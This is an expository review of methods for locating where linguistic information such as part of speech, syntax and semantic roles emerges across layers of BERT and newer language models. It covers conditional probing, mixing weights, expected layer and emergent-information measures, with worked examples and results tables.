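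Hewitt and colleagues found such a shift in real networks when they conditioned on the word embeddings. Part of speech and similar properties were accessible at deeper layers than earlier probing had suggested. Conditioning restores the word's identity, so the effect should be large for part of speech, where the word alone determines many of the tags, and smaller for tasks where words alone reveal little.

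A probe that receives both vectors can ignore one of them. With enough training data, it should do at least as well as a probe on either vector, so $C_i$ should be no smaller than $G_i$ and never negative. In a small experiment, $C_i$ can still fall below these bounds, because doubling the number of inputs makes overfitting easier. When $C_i$ is high, the information may come from layer $i$ itself or, through the residual connection, from any layer between the baseline and layer $i$. Finding the layer that produced it requires comparing each layer with a local baseline, the layer immediately below it.

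### Word identity and inflection in newer models

The argument for conditional probing assumes that word identity becomes harder to read in the upper layers. Evidence on such questions comes from a narrow set of models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers and finds that they focus too much on English, BERT and easily tested phenomena such as part of speech and agreement.

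Li and Subramani (2026) tested a wider range in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probing 25 models in six languages. The models ranged from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 and had between 124 million and 8 billion parameters. At each layer, one set of probes predicted a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and another predicted its inflection, meaning grammatical features such as past tense or plural.

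Lemmas were easiest to read in the early layers and became steadily harder with depth, while inflection remained readable by a linear probe at every layer. The assumption behind conditional probing therefore holds well beyond BERT, at least for linear probes. Because the curve for inflection is so level, its peak means little, and it is more useful to report the whole range of layers. The flatness is not surprising, because a word's form often reveals its inflection, as the ending of "walked" does. In decoder models, the researchers also took the vector of the word's last token, which often contains that ending.

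In most languages, the inflection probes were 40 to 60 percentage points more accurate on the real task than on a control task with random labels. This difference, called selectivity, was almost zero for the lemma probes. Li and Subramani interpret this as memorization, and note that the lemma task has thousands of classes, many of them rare. But predicting a lemma largely means identifying the word, which the control task also requires. Because the two tasks require much the same information, low selectivity does not undermine the finding that this information becomes harder to read.

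It is less clear whether word identity takes a nonlinear form in the upper layers or becomes less available to any practical probe, and Li and Subramani's experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities. They describe word identity as becoming increasingly nonlinear, which would mean that a more powerful probe could still recover it, but their results do not support this. Small neural networks predicted lemmas worse than linear probes in all the model families, by 0.2 to 0.5 on the same scale. The difference shrank with depth, but the networks did not overtake the linear probes. A sufficiently large network can in principle imitate a linear probe, so the networks' lower scores probably reflect the difficulty of training them on thousands of rare classes.

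The paper's claims have changed between versions. In October 2025 its title was *Echoes of BERT*, and it included eight linguistic tasks in English. That version claimed that modern models keep the order of the classical pipeline, with syntax in early layers, meaning and named entities in the middle, and discourse later. The version published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics has a different emphasis:

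| Claim | October 2025 | 2026 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks follow a pipeline order | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Inflection is linearly readable throughout | Yes | Kept |
| Word identity is strongest in early layers | Yes | Kept |
| Word identity becomes nonlinear with depth | Yes | Says only that it weakens |

A claim that modern models repeat BERT's pipeline therefore depends on the October version. The two remaining properties do not form an ordering of tasks. One peaks in an early layer and then declines, and the other is available in almost every layer.

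The 2026 abstract also relates the probe results to how the variation in the representations is spread across directions. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of 1,536 directions accounts for at least 90 percent of the variation between vectors. In BERT-base, it takes 451 of 768 directions to reach the same share. Inflection probes remain accurate in such compressed layers, so they may be using directions in which the vectors differ very little.

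Even where accuracy was high, the researchers could not always change the property easily. They added steering vectors, which push a representation towards another value such as past tense, and measured how far a probe's prediction moved. The average change was close to 1.0 where the effect was strongest, but it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 in some layers of the Qwen2.5 models. They did not test whether steering changed the text the models wrote.

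### Middle layers as features for other tasks

Researchers also use peaks to choose features for other systems. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues (2025) looked for the best features in three small models with different designs: BERT-base, the decoder Pythia-410m, and Mamba-370m, which updates a running state instead of using attention. They used each layer's output as a representation of the text and averaged that layer's scores on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark that includes classification, clustering and search.

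Intermediate layers gave better results than the last layer in all three models. Since Mamba has no attention, attention alone cannot explain this pattern. The researchers relate the pattern to a balance between compressing the input and preserving information about it. One of their measures is the entropy of the vectors within a prompt, which is higher when the tokens' vectors are spread more evenly across many directions.

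Training plausibly explains the drop at the end. The last layer has to supply what the model needs to predict a token, and a representation suited for that may not be good for judging whether two texts have similar meanings. Tikhomirova and Wulff likewise found that the last layer was rarely best for reading properties such as a word's concreteness.

These averages over many uses of whole texts are a good reason to try the middle layers first, but they don't show that any particular linguistic task is located there. The lemma results suggest that an earlier layer may work better for a system that depends on the exact words in a text.

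### Small gains, double peaks and spread-out information

The gain over the global baseline is the sum of the changes from one layer to the next, so a very small final improvement can determine which layer is the peak. In the BERT experiments, the probe for tense had reached 89.8 percent by layer 6, but its peak is at layer 9, where it scored 0.2 points higher.

Probe accuracy can peak in more than one range of layers. *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments on Llama-3.3-70B with very short texts. For a text such as "An apple", a probe had to predict whether the object had a property such as being edible. For relations and analogies, accuracy peaked in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy would identify only one of these ranges. The post covers one model and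 gives no settled explanation for the second peak. The model might compute something new there, or the same information might become easier to read again after being in a less convenient form in the layers between.

With little data, even the order of nearby peaks is uncertain. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognize which of 16 kinds of task a prompt contained. Spatial navigation and logical reasoning became recognizable in earlier layers than some other kinds. But with only 215 prompts, about 13 per kind, a single prompt can change the accuracy for a kind by more than 7 points. Bouwens therefore compares early, middle and late phases instead of ranking exact layers. The models differed even across these broad phases, and accuracy fell in the late layers of Mistral-7B.

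A single peak can hide differences within a task. In *What's so special about BERT's layers*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch version of BERT and multilingual BERT on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing, named entities and coreference in Dutch. They found that more complex tasks generally peaked in later layers. But when they examined part-of-speech tagging more closely, they found that the information was spread over more of the network than its peak suggested, and that different layers had different strengths.

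Overall accuracy cannot show whether different layers are accurate on different examples. Suppose layer 5 correctly tags 96 of 100 words and layer 8 tags 95, but layer 8 gets three of layer 5's four errors right. Under the peak rule, we would use only layer 5, although a probe with access to both layers might tag 99 words correctly. De Vries and colleagues conclude that combining layers may be more useful than selecting the one with the best overall score.

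## Weighting and accumulating layers: the 2019 study of BERT

Researchers can also locate a task with a probe that reads several layers at once, either by finding which layers the probe relies on most or by finding how far up the network it must read to answer correctly. Tenney and colleagues used both measures in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. The two measures placed the linguistic tasks in much the same order, but at very different depths.

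### Edge probing

The tasks and the probe come from *What do you learn from context?*, in which Tenney and colleagues introduced a format they call edge probing. Each example consists of one or two spans of text and the labels that apply to them. In "Mary pushed John", the pair of spans "pushed" and "Mary" has the agent label. Because every task has this format, the same probe design can work for all of them.

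Six of the eight tasks are the familiar ones, from part-of-speech tagging to coreference, and the other two concern meaning. Relation classification means identifying how two things are connected, for example that water pressure caused a burst. Semantic proto-roles are fine-grained properties of a participant in an event, such as whether Mary was aware of pushing John, and several can hold at once.

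The annotation supplies the spans, and the probe receives only BERT's vectors for the tokens inside them. The probe first reduces the dimension of these vectors with a learned linear map, then averages them within each span using learned weights. A two-layer neural network takes the result and outputs a separate probability for each possible label.

The researchers score the probe with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the probe finds). If the annotation contains 100 labels and the probe assigns 90, of which 81 are correct, its precision is 90 percent, its recall is 81 percent and its F1 is 85.3. The table shows their results for BERT-large, first for a probe that uses only the word embeddings and then for one that can use all the layers.

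| Task | Embeddings only (F1) | All layers (F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Named entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles (first of two datasets) | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Relations | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

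Context improves scores most for relations and least for named entities, whose type is usually clear from the name alone. BERT-base mostly scores within a point of BERT-large when the probe can use all the layers. In both models, a mixture of all layers worked better on average than the top layer joined to the embeddings (87.3 against 84.2 for BERT-large). Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that the most relevant information lies in the intermediate layers, but a single score for the whole network cannot show which ones.

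### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

The first measure comes from the way the probe combines the layers. For each task $\tau$, the probe has one adjustable number $a_\tau^{(\ell)}$ per layer. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$s_\tau^{(\ell)} = \frac{\exp a_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} \exp a_\tau^{(k)}}.$$

The probe's input for token $i$ is then the weighted sum of that token's vectors at all layers, multiplied by a learned scaling factor $\gamma_\tau$:

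$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Training adjusts the mixing weights together with the rest of the probe, while BERT's own weights stay frozen. If more of layer 12 would reduce the probe's errors, layer 12's weight rises and the others shrink. Tenney and colleagues read a high weight as evidence that the layer holds more information relevant to the task. To summarize the weights in one number, they take the average layer number, weighted by $s_\tau$, and call it the centre of gravity:

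$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\tau^{(\ell)}.$$

For example, weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.20 on layers 0 to 4 give a centre of gravity of 0.15 + 0.40 + 1.05 + 0.80 = 2.40.

BERT-large has 25 layers, counting the embeddings. A probe that relied on layer 12 alone would have a centre of gravity of 12, and so would a probe that used all 25 equally. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

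$$K(s_\tau) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log\left((L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\right).$$

It is 0 when all the weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on fewer layers.

### Cumulative scoring and the expected layer

Mixing weights come from a probe that has access to every layer, and they are the same for every example, so they cannot show how early a particular example could have been solved. Single-layer probes cannot show this either, because the information may be spread over several layers and later layers may discard some of it.

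For the second measure, the researchers therefore train a series of probes, $P_\tau^{(0)}, P_\tau^{(1)}, \ldots, P_\tau^{(L)}$. Probe $P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ mixes layers 0 to $\ell$ and cannot see anything above. Each probe can imitate the one before it by giving the new layer almost no weight, so its score should not fall, apart from accidents of training. The differential score is the improvement that the new layer brings on held-out data:

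$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell)}\big) - \text{Score}\big(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)}\big).$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these improvements:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\tau^{(\ell)}}.$$

The denominator is the last probe's score minus the layer-0 score, because the scores in between cancel. The next table adds invented cumulative scores to the four-layer accuracy curve from the first section.

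| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of this layer alone | 70 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 85 |
| Score of this layer with all lower ones | 70 | 82 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| Differential score | – | 12 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Layer 4 alone performs worse than layer 3, but adding it to the lower layers still raises the score by one point. The expected layer is (1 × 12 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 21, or 1.67. With the mixing weights from the earlier example, the same task would have a centre of gravity of 2.40.

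If the score is accuracy, and no example goes from right to wrong as layers are added, the expected layer is the average layer at which the probe first gets an example right, counting only the examples it gets wrong at layer 0 and right once all layers are added. With F1 this is only an approximation, because F1 is not an average over examples. For part-of-speech tagging, where the probe already gets 89 percent of the tags right at layer 0, the expected layer describes only the small minority of words that the probe needed BERT's context to tag correctly.

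The centre of gravity summarizes which layers are most useful in combination, while the expected layer estimates how many layers a probe needs to label a typical example correctly. The centre of gravity is calculated from weights learned on training examples, and the expected layer from differential scores on held-out examples. An ordering of tasks that appears in both measures is therefore less likely to be a side effect of either one.

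### The order of the tasks

On both measures, part-of-speech tags come first in BERT-large, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order is the same in BERT-base, and each task falls at roughly the same depth as a fraction of the network's layers.

The position of named entities is less clear. In their abstract, Tenney and colleagues place them between parsing and semantic roles, but De Vries and colleagues, summarizing the same study, put them before dependency parsing. The probe can label many names correctly once layer 1 is added to its input, which lowers the expected layer, but it keeps improving in small steps as much higher layers are added.

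Syntactic tasks were also easier to locate than semantic ones. Their mixing weights were concentrated on a few layers, while the weights for semantic tasks were spread across the network. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to equal and the cumulative scores kept improving through nearly all the layers, so a single layer number describes these two tasks poorly. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT lacks a good representation of these properties or whether semantic information is harder to localize in general.

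### Early gains and late weights

The measures give different depths for many tasks. In BERT-large, the differential scores for these tasks are highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. The expected layer alone would place most of the tasks in the lower third of the network, and the centre of gravity alone would place the same tasks near the middle or above.

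Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow shortcuts. A probe can guess many labels from simple statistics about the words and their neighbours, which BERT needs only a few layers to combine. The probe may need much later layers to label harder examples correctly.

An invented example shows how this produces the gap. Suppose context helps with 100 examples, of which 80 become solvable at layer 3 and 20 at layer 15. The expected layer is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4. But a probe with access to every layer has to solve all 100, so it needs layer 15 for the last 20. If the other 80 can still be solved from layer 15, the probe can put most of its weight there, and its centre of gravity will be close to 15. The real weights fit this account, because where they were concentrated, the largest ones lay at or just above the last layers that still improved the score.

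The experiments on ELMo in *What do you learn from context?* give independent support for the shortcuts, although they concern an older, recurrent model. Tenney and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's word vectors from before any context enters, including those of one neighbouring word on each side. This closed 72 percent of the gap between the context-free vectors and the full model, averaged over the tasks. Two words on each side closed 79 percent. For relations, giving the probe the sentence's words in no particular order captured more than 70 percent of ELMo's improvement, since a word like "caused" often identifies the relation. The neighbouring words helped less with coreference and other semantic tasks, which is consistent with their later expected layers in BERT.

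A task can therefore have an early expected layer, and so come early in the ordering, because its test set contains many easy examples, even if BERT resolves the difficult ones as late as those of any other task.

### "He smoked Toronto in the playoffs"

The averages don't show the order in which information about a single sentence becomes readable. To examine this, Tenney and colleagues used sentences from OntoNotes, a corpus with annotations for five of the eight tasks, and recorded what the cumulative probes predicted at each layer of BERT-base. For most words, the probes already predicted the correct label at layer 0, so the researchers selected sentences that looked ambiguous.

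One of them begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Here "smoked" is slang for beating an opponent badly, and "Toronto" is a baseball team. In the lowest layers, the entity probe incorrectly labels "Toronto" as a geopolitical entity, as if it meant the city. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic-role probe has settled on the label ARG1, meaning that Toronto is the one being beaten. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity probe changes its label to organization. This reverses the average order, in which entity types are resolved before semantic roles.

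Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is a broadcaster. At first, the part-of-speech probe labels "today" as an ordinary noun and the entity probe labels it as a date. The first label changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the second changes to organization in layers 4 and 5. The role probe doesn't identify "china today" as a possible agent of "blacked out" until layers 6 to 9. This order is closer to the usual one, but even the part-of-speech label changes well after layer 1.

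Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can, and often does, revise low-level decisions using higher-level information. The traces show that the probes' low-level answers change after the higher-level ones, but not that one change causes the other. In the Toronto sentence, the words "playoffs" and "hits" could lead to the organization label without any help from the semantic role. Each layer also has a separately trained probe, so a borderline label may change partly because the probe is different. And since the researchers looked for ambiguous sentences, the examples do not show how often such revisions occur in ordinary text.

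### One encoder, and vectors of different lengths

Tenney and colleagues call their work exploratory. They studied only BERT and left it to others to test whether the trends hold for other models. They also recommend combining probes with studies of a model's behaviour, since probes alone do not show which information the model uses.

In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues examined other models and found a problem with the mixing weights. A layer's effect on the weighted sum depends on the length of its vectors as well as on its weight. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, it needs ten times the weight to contribute equally. In XLNet, a 2019 model that predicts the words of a sentence in varying orders, the embedding vectors are far shorter than those of the other layers. An earlier study had found large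 mixing weights on XLNet's embeddings and concluded that coreference relied heavily on the embeddings. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weights merely offset the short vectors.

BERT's vectors have similar lengths at all layers, so this problem should affect the 2019 results much less, though Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences might matter. The vectors can be rescaled to a common length before mixing, but for their main results Fayyaz and colleagues measured the description length of the labels at each layer separately. They expressed it as compression, the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the description length, and computed a centre of gravity using compression in place of the mixing weights.

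The information for five tasks was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. All three models had 12 layers, so the difference must come from their design or training. ELECTRA learns to detect which words in a text another network has replaced, whereas BERT learns to recover the original words. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that BERT and XLNet lose some linguistic information near the top because they are trained to predict particular words, while ELECTRA's objective still rewards keeping that information. They did not test this by training otherwise identical models on the two objectives.

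### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries and colleagues also applied both kinds of multi-layer analysis to their Dutch model, BERTje, and to multilingual BERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. They had two datasets each for part of speech and dependencies, one from Wikipedia and one from news, so they could check whether the mixing weights depended on the text. The curves for the two sources were mostly the same.

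The tasks followed roughly the English order. The weights usually peaked between layers 5 and 9 and then declined, and for every dataset they peaked earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. De Vries and colleagues tentatively suggest that multilingual BERT, with so many languages and a large shared vocabulary, may have to start turning its representations back into particular words at an earlier layer. They compare peaks rather than centres of gravity because the two agree only when the weights form a roughly symmetrical hump.

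Some of the differential scores were negative in the upper layers, probably because of overfitting. Negative scores distort the expected layer because they subtract from both its numerator and its denominator. The total improvement can also be very small. Accuracy on named entities ranged only from 97.9 to 99.1 percent across all the probes, partly because the test included many spans that were not names. An expected layer for that task would be calculated from an improvement of about one percentage point.

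At some layers, the cumulative probe improved while the single-layer probe got worse. The new layer evidently made some information easier to read and other information harder. To find out what information changed, the researchers looked at part-of-speech errors in the 26 single-layer probes, one for each of the 13 layers of the two models. About 85 percent of the test words were labeled correctly by all 26 probes, and the other 1,720 were mislabeled by at least one.

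Among these words, the probes' accuracy on closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose over the first six layers and then stayed level. Accuracy kept rising for longer on verbs than on nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to recognize in the upper layers. The models do not resolve the part of speech of an ambiguous word like the Dutch "maar" at a single layer. "Maar" can be a conjunction ("but") or an adverb ("only"). In one sentence where it was a conjunction, the probes called it an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 of BERTje and at layers 3 to 7 of multilingual BERT, and labeled it correctly at the other layers.

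### The expected layer of a syntactic tree

Work on assigning tasks to layers has since become less common. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) attributes the decline to methods that could not disentangle their results. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) still builds on edge probing to study analogies, but cites evidence that grammatical features are spread throughout GPT-2's layers and vary with sentence complexity.

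Averages over layers are also still used. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports a "center of mass" that weights each layer by the accuracy of a probe trained on that layer alone. The formula resembles the centre of gravity, but it gives a large weight to every layer where accuracy is high. For the invented accuracy curve, the result is 2.09, barely above the midpoint of 2.

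*Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the expected layer to the parts of a single syntactic tree. In "The concert caused a major stir", the main verb "caused" connects to "concert" and "stir". The study calls these links the macro-structure. The links inside each phrase, such as those from "stir" to "a" and "major", are micro-structures. If BERT builds trees from the bottom up, the micro-structures should have lower expected layers than the macro-structure.

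The method needs a score for each part of the tree, which it gets from a structural probe, a technique from 2019. The probe learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance between two words' vectors after multiplication,

$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert_2,$$

approximates the number of links between the two words in the tree. A standard algorithm then connects all the words using the shortest total distance, and the score is the share of correct links that this recovers. The researchers trained one such probe for each layer, using a mixture of that layer and all the lower ones, as in cumulative scoring. They calculated the gains separately for the macro-structure and each micro-structure. The data were 50,000 single-clause English sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser.

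In BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer for all four sentence patterns the researchers tested, as the bottom-up account predicts. In two sizes of GPT-2, the micro- and macro-structures had similar expected layers. The researchers caution that, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, their method does not capture how the model builds a tree over time.

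The result for BERT may partly reflect the distance between words. A noun and its article are usually close together, while a verb and its object can be several words apart, and links between nearby words are easier to recover from local cues. Comparing macro- and micro-links of the same length would separate the effect of distance from the effect of link type.

The researchers also examined whether the timing of structure formation affects performance. They used sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the singular "architect" might lead the model to prefer "avoids". BERT-base preferred the grammatical version in 984 of 1,000 pairs and BERT-large in 983. When BERT-base failed, its macro-structure tended to form earlier than in successful cases, and when BERT-large failed, it tended to form later. The researchers infer that an intermediate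 range of layers is optimal for putting the sentence together. With only 16 and 17 failures, and opposite patterns in the two models, this is a hypothesis at best. Testing it would require changing when the structure forms and checking whether agreement errors follow.

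## Measuring where information is added

The expected layer is an average of gains, so one large gain and many small ones can give the same number. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022) look at each gain separately. They place a task at the layer where the probe improves most over the layer just below it, the local baseline. They also calculate each layer's share of the total improvement so that they can compare tasks with very different probe accuracies.

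### Gains over the previous layer

The simplest local measure is the difference between the accuracies of neighbouring layers:

$$g_i = \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i) - \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i-1).$$

The gain at a layer is the change in accuracy from the previous layer. It shows how steeply the accuracy curve rises, and anyone who has the curve can calculate it without further experiments. For an invented curve of 70, 82, 86, 88 and 85 percent at layers 0 to 4, the gains at layers 1 to 4 are 12, 4, 2 and −3 points.

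A layer can make some information easier to read and other information harder, and $g_i$ shows only the balance. To separate the two effects, Kunz and Kuhlmann apply conditional probing with the previous layer as the baseline, where Hewitt and colleagues had used layer 0. The probe receives both layers, end to end:

$$c_i = \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i \text{ with layer } i-1) - \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i-1).$$

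This takes more experiments. A 12-layer model needs 13 probes on single layers and 12 on pairs, or 250 training runs per task with ten random seeds. The next table adds invented scores for the pairs.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of this layer alone (%) | 70 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 85 |
| Accuracy together with the previous layer (%) | – | 82 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Gain $g_i$ | – | 12 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
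| Conditional gain $c_i$ | – | 12 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Layer 4 alone is worse than layer 3 alone, but a probe with both does better than either, so layer 4 must add something that was not readable at layer 3. It adds 2 points. It also makes other information harder to read, because a probe that has both layers and then loses layer 3 drops from 90 to 85 percent. The simple gain is the difference between the two effects, 2 − 5 = −3. The same relation holds at every layer:

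$$g_i = c_i - \big[\text{Acc}(\text{layer } i \text{ with layer } i-1) - \text{Acc}(\text{layer } i)\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the conditional measure applied in reverse, from layer $i$ down to layer $i-1$. Kunz and Kuhlmann mention such a reversed measure as a way to track information loss.

### Shares of the total gain

To compare tasks, Kunz and Kuhlmann turn the conditional gains into shares, which they call emergent information (EMI). They replace any negative gain with zero and divide by the sum over all $L$ layers:

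$$\text{EMI}_i = \frac{\max(0, c_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} \max(0, c_k)}.$$

As a control, they also compute the shares from the simple gains $g_i$. For the invented model, the results are:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without conditioning (%) | 67 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Share with conditioning, EMI (%) | 57 | 19 | 14 | 10 |

Without the replacement, a loss near the top can give a meaningless location. Suppose the five accuracies were cumulative scores, from probes that each see one more layer than the last. The expected layer weights each layer number by its gain, so it would be

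$$\frac{1 \times 12 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 4 \times (-3)}{12 + 4 + 2 - 3} = \frac{14}{15} \approx 0.93.$$

This result is below layer 1, the lowest layer that could have contributed anything. The loss at layer 4 subtracts 12 from the numerator but only 3 from the denominator, so a decline at the top of the network moves the task's estimated location towards the bottom. De Vries and colleagues found negative gains in upper layers, although in theory cumulative scores should not fall. Setting the loss to zero gives 26/18, or 1.44.

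However, clipping at zero hides drops in accuracy. If accuracy at layer 4 fell to 60 percent instead of 85, the shares without conditioning would be the same. Li and Subramani found that a word's dictionary form becomes steadily harder to read after the early layers of modern models. The clipped shares would be zero for most of those layers, so they would not show this decline, which is the main feature of the curve.

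Recovered information also counts as new. If accuracy is 70, 82, 78 and 82 percent at layers 0 to 3, the gains are 12, −4 and 4 points, and the shares are 75, 0 and 25 percent. Layer 3's share is 25 percent even though it only returns accuracy to its layer 1 level.

### Seven BERT models and two pairs of tasks

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested the measures on seven monolingual BERT-base models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. For each language, they took 1,000 random sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts annotated for grammatical structure using the same scheme across languages. Their probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and they averaged its accuracy over ten random seeds before calculating any gains.

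They chose two pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same format, but one plausibly needs more processing than the other.

The first pair is part-of-speech tagging for usual and unusual tags. A word's usual tag is the one it has most often. If "watch" is mostly a verb in the data, its verb tag is usual and its noun tag is unusual. The researchers expected the information for unusual tags to emerge in deeper layers, since a probe cannot get them right just by remembering each word's most common tag.

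In the second pair, the probe has to find a word's syntactic parent (the word it attaches to) or its grandparent (the parent's parent). The answer is a relative position. In "Mary pushed the door", the parent of "the" is "door", one word to the right, and its grandparent is "pushed", one word to the left. The researchers left out distances greater than 15 words. They expected grandparents to emerge later than parents because Blevins and colleagues had found a similar order in recurrent networks.

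### The order by peak and by largest gain

The table shows the layer at which each measure is highest, averaged over the seven models.

| Measure | Usual tags | Unusual tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Conditional gain over layer 0 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Gain over the previous layer | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Conditional gain over the previous layer | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

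Both pairs are in the expected order by peak accuracy, and unusual tags peak later than usual ones in every model. The local measures reverse the order for tags. The largest gain for unusual tags comes at layer 1 in five models and at layer 2 in the other two, while the average for usual tags is about one layer later. The local measures show no meaningful difference between parents and grandparents.

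The reversal makes sense given how the two sets differ at layer 0. Probes can tag most usual cases correctly from the word alone, so later layers can add little, and small differences determine which layer adds the most. Unusual tags depend on context, which first becomes available at layer 1. In English BERT, layer 1 raises accuracy on unusual tags by roughly 10 points. Accuracy then improves in smaller steps, so it peaks much later than the layer with the largest gain.

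Hewitt and colleagues found that conditioning on layer 0 moves the peak for part of speech to deeper layers. They suggested unusual tags as a likely reason, because layer 0 already helps with the usual ones. If so, the conditional gain over layer 0 should peak later for unusual tags, but it peaked earlier for them in four of the seven models. The average peak for unusual tags is slightly later only because of Turkish BERT, where the gain peaks at layer 11 for unusual tags and layer 3 for usual ones. Conditioning on layer 0 generally moved the peaks deeper in these models too, but unusual tags do not seem to be the reason.

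The layer with the largest gain distinguishes poorly between tasks. Across seven models and four tasks, the largest simple gain falls in layers 1 to 4 in all 28 cases, and in layer 1 or 2 in 21 of them. Accuracy peaks, by contrast, range from layer 2 to layer 11. For almost any task that needs context, accuracy rises steeply at first and then slowly over many layers, so the largest gain comes early even if one task keeps improving for much longer than another.

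### Shares of the first three layers

To capture the later improvement, Kunz and Kuhlmann add up the EMI of the lowest layers. A task for which these layers contribute a smaller share comes later in the model. If all 12 layers contributed equally, the first three would account for 25 percent. The actual averages are far higher:

| Layers | Usual tags (%) | Unusual tags (%) | Parent (%) | Grandparent (%) |
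|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 35 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 and 2 | 54 | 62 | 47 | 40 |
| 1 to 3 | 76 | 77 | 67 | 61 |

By this measure, the models gain information about parents earlier than about grandparents, as expected. The largest gains did not show this order. By layer 3, the models have made 67 percent of their total gains for parents and 61 percent for grandparents.

For tags, the reversed order is mostly limited to layer 1, where the difference is 12 points. By layer 3, it is less than 1 point. The share is larger for unusual tags in five of the seven models at layer 1, but in only three over the first three layers. The data therefore support the claim that unusual tags benefit more from the first layer of context, but not that the model has largely finished processing them before the usual ones.

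Conditioning on the previous layer made little difference to these comparisons. For tags, it changed the shares by an average of 5.6 points, while the paired tasks differed by an average of 16.9 points. For parents and grandparents, the averages were 3.9 and 11.1 points. Kunz and Kuhlmann still prefer the conditional version on theoretical grounds, since it accounts for information in the previous layer that the current one lacks, but they consider the simple version justifiable when tasks differ this clearly. The accuracy curves published in older probing studies can therefore give a reasonable first estimate of where information emerges.

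### Variation between the models

The averages hide large differences. This table gives the share of the first three layers in each model.

| Model | Usual tags (%) | Unusual tags (%) | Parent (%) | Grandparent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 87 | 70 | 79 | 81 |
| English | 83 | 75 | 79 | 57 |
| Finnish | 76 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| German | 47 | 75 | 69 | 52 |
| Hebrew | 97 | 90 | 27 | 51 |
| Swedish | 58 | 89 | 78 | 67 |
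| Turkish | 80 | 52 | 64 | 54 |

Parents have a larger early share than grandparents in five models, but not in the Czech or Hebrew models. Even among models that agree on the order, the difference varies widely. It is 22 points in English BERT and only 6 in Finnish BERT. In most models, the gains for tags are largest at the start and then shrink, but in the Czech and Turkish models they first rise. Layer 1 contributes only 3 percent of the gain for unusual tags in Turkish BERT, compared with 55 percent in Finnish BERT.

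Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute these differences to the languages, because the models also differ in their training data and in some details of training, and seven models are too few to separate the causes. They suggest training parallel models while holding the other variables constant.

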